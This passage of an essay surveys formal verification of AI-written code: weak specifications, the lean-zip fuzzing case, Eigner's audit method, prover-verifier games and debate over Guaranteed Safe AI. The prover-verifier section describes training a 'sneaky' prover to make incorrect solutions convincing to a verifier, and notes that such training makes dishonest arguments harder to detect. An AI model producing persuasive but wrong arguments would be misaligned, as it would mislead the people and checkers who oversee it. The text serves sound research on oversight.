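Their own system requires every proof to refer to a stated specification, and some of its verified programs were still wrong. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs failed hidden tests. In a simple example, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification, named `MaxCorrect`, requires only that the answer is not negative. A program that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. A reviewer who saw that Dafny had proved `MaxCorrect` might not think to read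 its definition.

It is reasonable to ask a person to read the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, but program specifications are not always that short. In VeriContest, a specification for reversing the digits of a number is no shorter than the function that does it, because the specification must cover negative numbers and results too large to store. For such functions, a person might as well read the code.

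In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), de Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For sorting, it could repeatedly take the smallest remaining number from the list. An AI system then writes a fast version and proves that the two always agree. This saves the most reading when the code is complicated because it has to be fast. Amazon's Cedar, a language for access rules, has a Lean model about a tenth the size of the Rust code that customers run (de Moura, *Lean*, 2026). Every night, Amazon compares the two programs on about 100 million random inputs, which gives strong evidence that they agree but doesn't prove it.

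People can also prove a narrow property instead of full correctness. A Google engineer proved that a fast but risky operation in an image decoder never reads outside its array. This property is easy to state, and proving it rules out one dangerous kind of error, though it does not show that the pictures come out right.

### A fault beneath the proofs

The best-known test of a verified program in 2026 was of lean-zip, a Lean rewrite of the widely used compression library zlib. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude write lean-zip, and Claude then proved that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and decompressing the result returns the original.

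By itself, this theorem is another weak specification, because two functions that return their input unchanged satisfy it without compressing anything. Lean-zip has further proofs about its parts, and it passed zlib's existing tests, so it does compress. But the evidence that it can exchange files with other programs comes from those tests, not from the main theorem.

In April, the author of *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip and had a Claude agent attack what was left. The agent ran the code more than 105 million times on generated inputs, looking mainly for crashes and memory errors, and found two faults:

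- The Lean *runtime*, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on, had a memory error. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.
- The part of lean-zip that opens archive files could run out of memory and crash when a file was malformed. Nobody had proved anything about that part.

The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. The post presents this as a success for verification, but it is partly due to Lean, which prevents most memory errors even in programs without proofs. The unproved archive code had no memory errors of its own either. The experiment therefore located the remaining faults but did not measure how many the proofs had prevented.

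The theorems covered neither fault, but the two faults need different remedies. More proofs about lean-zip would have caught the archive fault if somebody had thought to require that malformed files do no harm. No proof about lean-zip could have caught the runtime fault, because they all assume the runtime works. But a single repair to the runtime protects every Lean program that uses it.

### Auditing work that is only partly formal

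A research report may contain a theorem, a statistical analysis and a simulation, along with claims that no tool can check. Eigner and colleagues propose an audit for such work, to find out whether each check really addressed the author's claim. Its main steps are:

1. Copy out the claims word for word before running any tool, and then leave them unchanged. This prevents anyone from replacing a claim with an easier one when a check fails.
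2. Write each tool's version of a claim directly from the frozen text, never from another tool's code, so that one misreading does not spread to every check.
3. Translate each check back into a plain sentence, such as "the code checks the identity for a = 2, b = 3 only", and compare it with the claim.
4. Change one hypothesis, number or piece of data at a time and run the check again.
5. If a claim has two readings and the choice could change the verdict, check both and let a person decide which one the author meant.

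The fourth step is useful because it does not depend on anyone's reading of the code. Suppose a report claims that a drug reduced deaths among patients over 65. The auditor changes 65 to 40 in the analysis and runs it again. If the result stays exactly the same, the program probably never applied the age limit, though the data may also include nobody between 40 and 65. In mathematics, a proof that still works without one of its conditions may be more general than its author realised, so the auditor still has to find out why the change made no difference.

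Eigner and colleagues tried part of the method on two claims. One was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. Lean and the Wolfram Language proved this directly. MATLAB could not, so the MATLAB code split the numbers into six groups by their remainder on division by 6 and checked each group. The back-translation showed that the code had left a gap by not checking that the six groups cover every number. The groups do cover every number, unlike the cases in the false proof about n² − 1.

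The other claim was that the largest value of x × e⁻ˣ, for x of at least 0, is 0.37. The true value is 1/e, or about 0.3679. The system refuted the reading that the value is exactly 0.37, proved the reading that it rounds to 0.37, and let the author choose between them.

This run illustrates the method but does not evaluate it. It covered the tool checks and the back-translation but not the audit itself, which includes the step that changes one hypothesis at a time. Eigner and colleagues have also built a version for statistics but report no results from it. Nobody has measured how many errors the method finds or how much human time it takes. One weakness is that the same AI model wrote the formulations for every tool and translated them back. It could misread a claim the same way each time and then translate its misreading back into the author's words.

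Report writers could adopt the method's wording rules now with little effort. A report may use "proved" only for a general proof or an exact certificate, "checked on examples" when a tool tried particular cases, and "numerically supported" for approximate calculations. Readers can then see what kind of evidence supports each claim without opening any files.

### Training models to be easier to check

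Where no tool can check an argument, a person or a weaker AI system has to follow it. More accurate AI output is not necessarily easier to follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a GPT-4-class model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, although the answers were right. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

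Kirchner and colleagues then trained a prover together with a much smaller verifier, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using the prover's earlier work.
2. The prover plays two roles. As a "helpful" prover it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and as a "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones that the verifier accepts.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training material, and the next round begins.

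Over the training rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people judged the helpful solutions more accurately even though the training used no human judgements. The final solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained model's but were correct far more often.

The training had two drawbacks. The model answered fewer questions correctly than the one trained only for accuracy, about 60% compared with 80%, which Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. People also found the sneaky solutions harder to detect, though this finding comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. The same training produces clearer honest arguments and more convincing dishonest ones, so users have to be sure which kind they are getting.

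*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses two models. A solver learns only to find correct answers, and a translator learns to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a small verifier can check them. The translator must keep the solver's answer, but during training it loses reward if it makes a wrong answer look convincing. The solver alone was right on 57.0% of test questions, the pair on 56.9%, and a model trained in roughly the older way on 22.3%.

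That removes the tax, at least for old and small models on school mathematics. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge, which was the purpose of rewriting them. Leading models do not yet seem to receive much training of this kind. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that weaker models' ability to follow stronger ones is mostly a by-product of other training choices.

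Both methods use the terms "completeness" and "soundness" from interactive proofs, but without the guarantees. A trained verifier has only learned to reject the kinds of false argument it saw in training. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal outcome of their game would be sound, but only if provers could follow any strategy, and no actual training procedure is guaranteed to reach that outcome. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that the ideal outcome need not be sound in a general version of the game where the prover sends a single message. They recommend letting the verifier ask several rounds of questions, which in theory extends what it can check from NP to PSPACE.

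### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to apply formal proof to the behaviour of AI systems in the world. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a programme for this called *Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe in that model, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification. A related programme, which Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono named *scalable formal oversight*, covers various formal methods for auditing AI output, especially code.

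*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) supports formal methods as one tool among several but disputes the premises behind the larger claims made for them. One premise is that people can prove useful things about an AI model's behaviour. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Proofs that treat the model's rounded arithmetic as exact also may not apply to the real system.

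This is a serious objection to proving things about the AI model, but not to proving things about its work. Nobody had to understand Claude's parameters to check its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The same approach can work for actions if a separate program blocks every action that lacks a valid proof of safety. The difficulty is then in defining "safe" and in accurately modeling the world that the proof is about.

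Hatfield-Dodds argues that proponents have therefore only moved the problem, since they must now show that the model of the world is accurate. Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It stops within v²/2a, or 1 metre, so a proof can guarantee that it never hits a person standing 1.5 metres away when it starts to brake. On a wet floor that halves its braking, the robot needs 2 metres to stop and hits the person, even though the proof is still valid.

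The engineers can instead assume only that the robot brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared or more. The guarantee then covers wet floors too, but the robot must slow to about 1.2 metres per second. They can also have the robot measure its braking and stop work when the measurement falls below the assumed value. These remedies work when a few known quantities determine what is safe. They do not help against a danger that nobody accounted for, such as a person who steps out from behind a shelf.

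For some proposals the necessary model does not exist. Hatfield-Dodds cites a paper in which Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Biologists don't know enough about the human body to say what such a proof would have to show. A machine could usefully prove that an order matches nothing on a list of known dangerous sequences, but this is much weaker than proving that the DNA is safe.

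This approach also assumes that people can specify what they want. Miranda sees no reason in principle why even love should be beyond formal expression. That may be true, but somebody must still write the specification and recognise whether it is the right one. Most of the specifications that Silva and colleagues examined did not determine the answer, even for functions of a few lines. People also disagree about what they want, and de Moura observes that the specification of a voting system or a medical device contains value judgements. A formal specification does not resolve those disagreements, but it does let everyone see which choice somebody made.

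A specification can be useful without describing everything people value. For example, "the program never sends customer data outside the company" is much easier to state than "the program treats customers well". A set of such prohibitions can prevent many serious harms, but a program that satisfies them should not be called safe without qualification.

The remaining objection is that people may work on what they can verify and neglect what they cannot, or report the verified share as though it measured the whole. The 99.1% of programs that Dafny accepted show how easily this can happen. Competition pushes companies the other way, toward systems that nobody can verify. Hatfield-Dodds expects that explicitly written software will not match machine learning at the tasks where machine learning is strongest. If that is right, companies will keep using unverifiable systems for those tasks, and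 the risks of those systems will still need other kinds of safety work.

Cheaper proofs weaken the first part of this objection. A proof that takes 20 work-years competes with other safety work for people and money, but one that costs about a dollar takes little away from it. Cheaper proofs don't address the second part, and may make matters worse by filling reports with verified claims that nobody needed. A project can counter this by listing its most important requirements before any proving starts, then reporting how many are proved, how many are only tested, and how many are unchecked.
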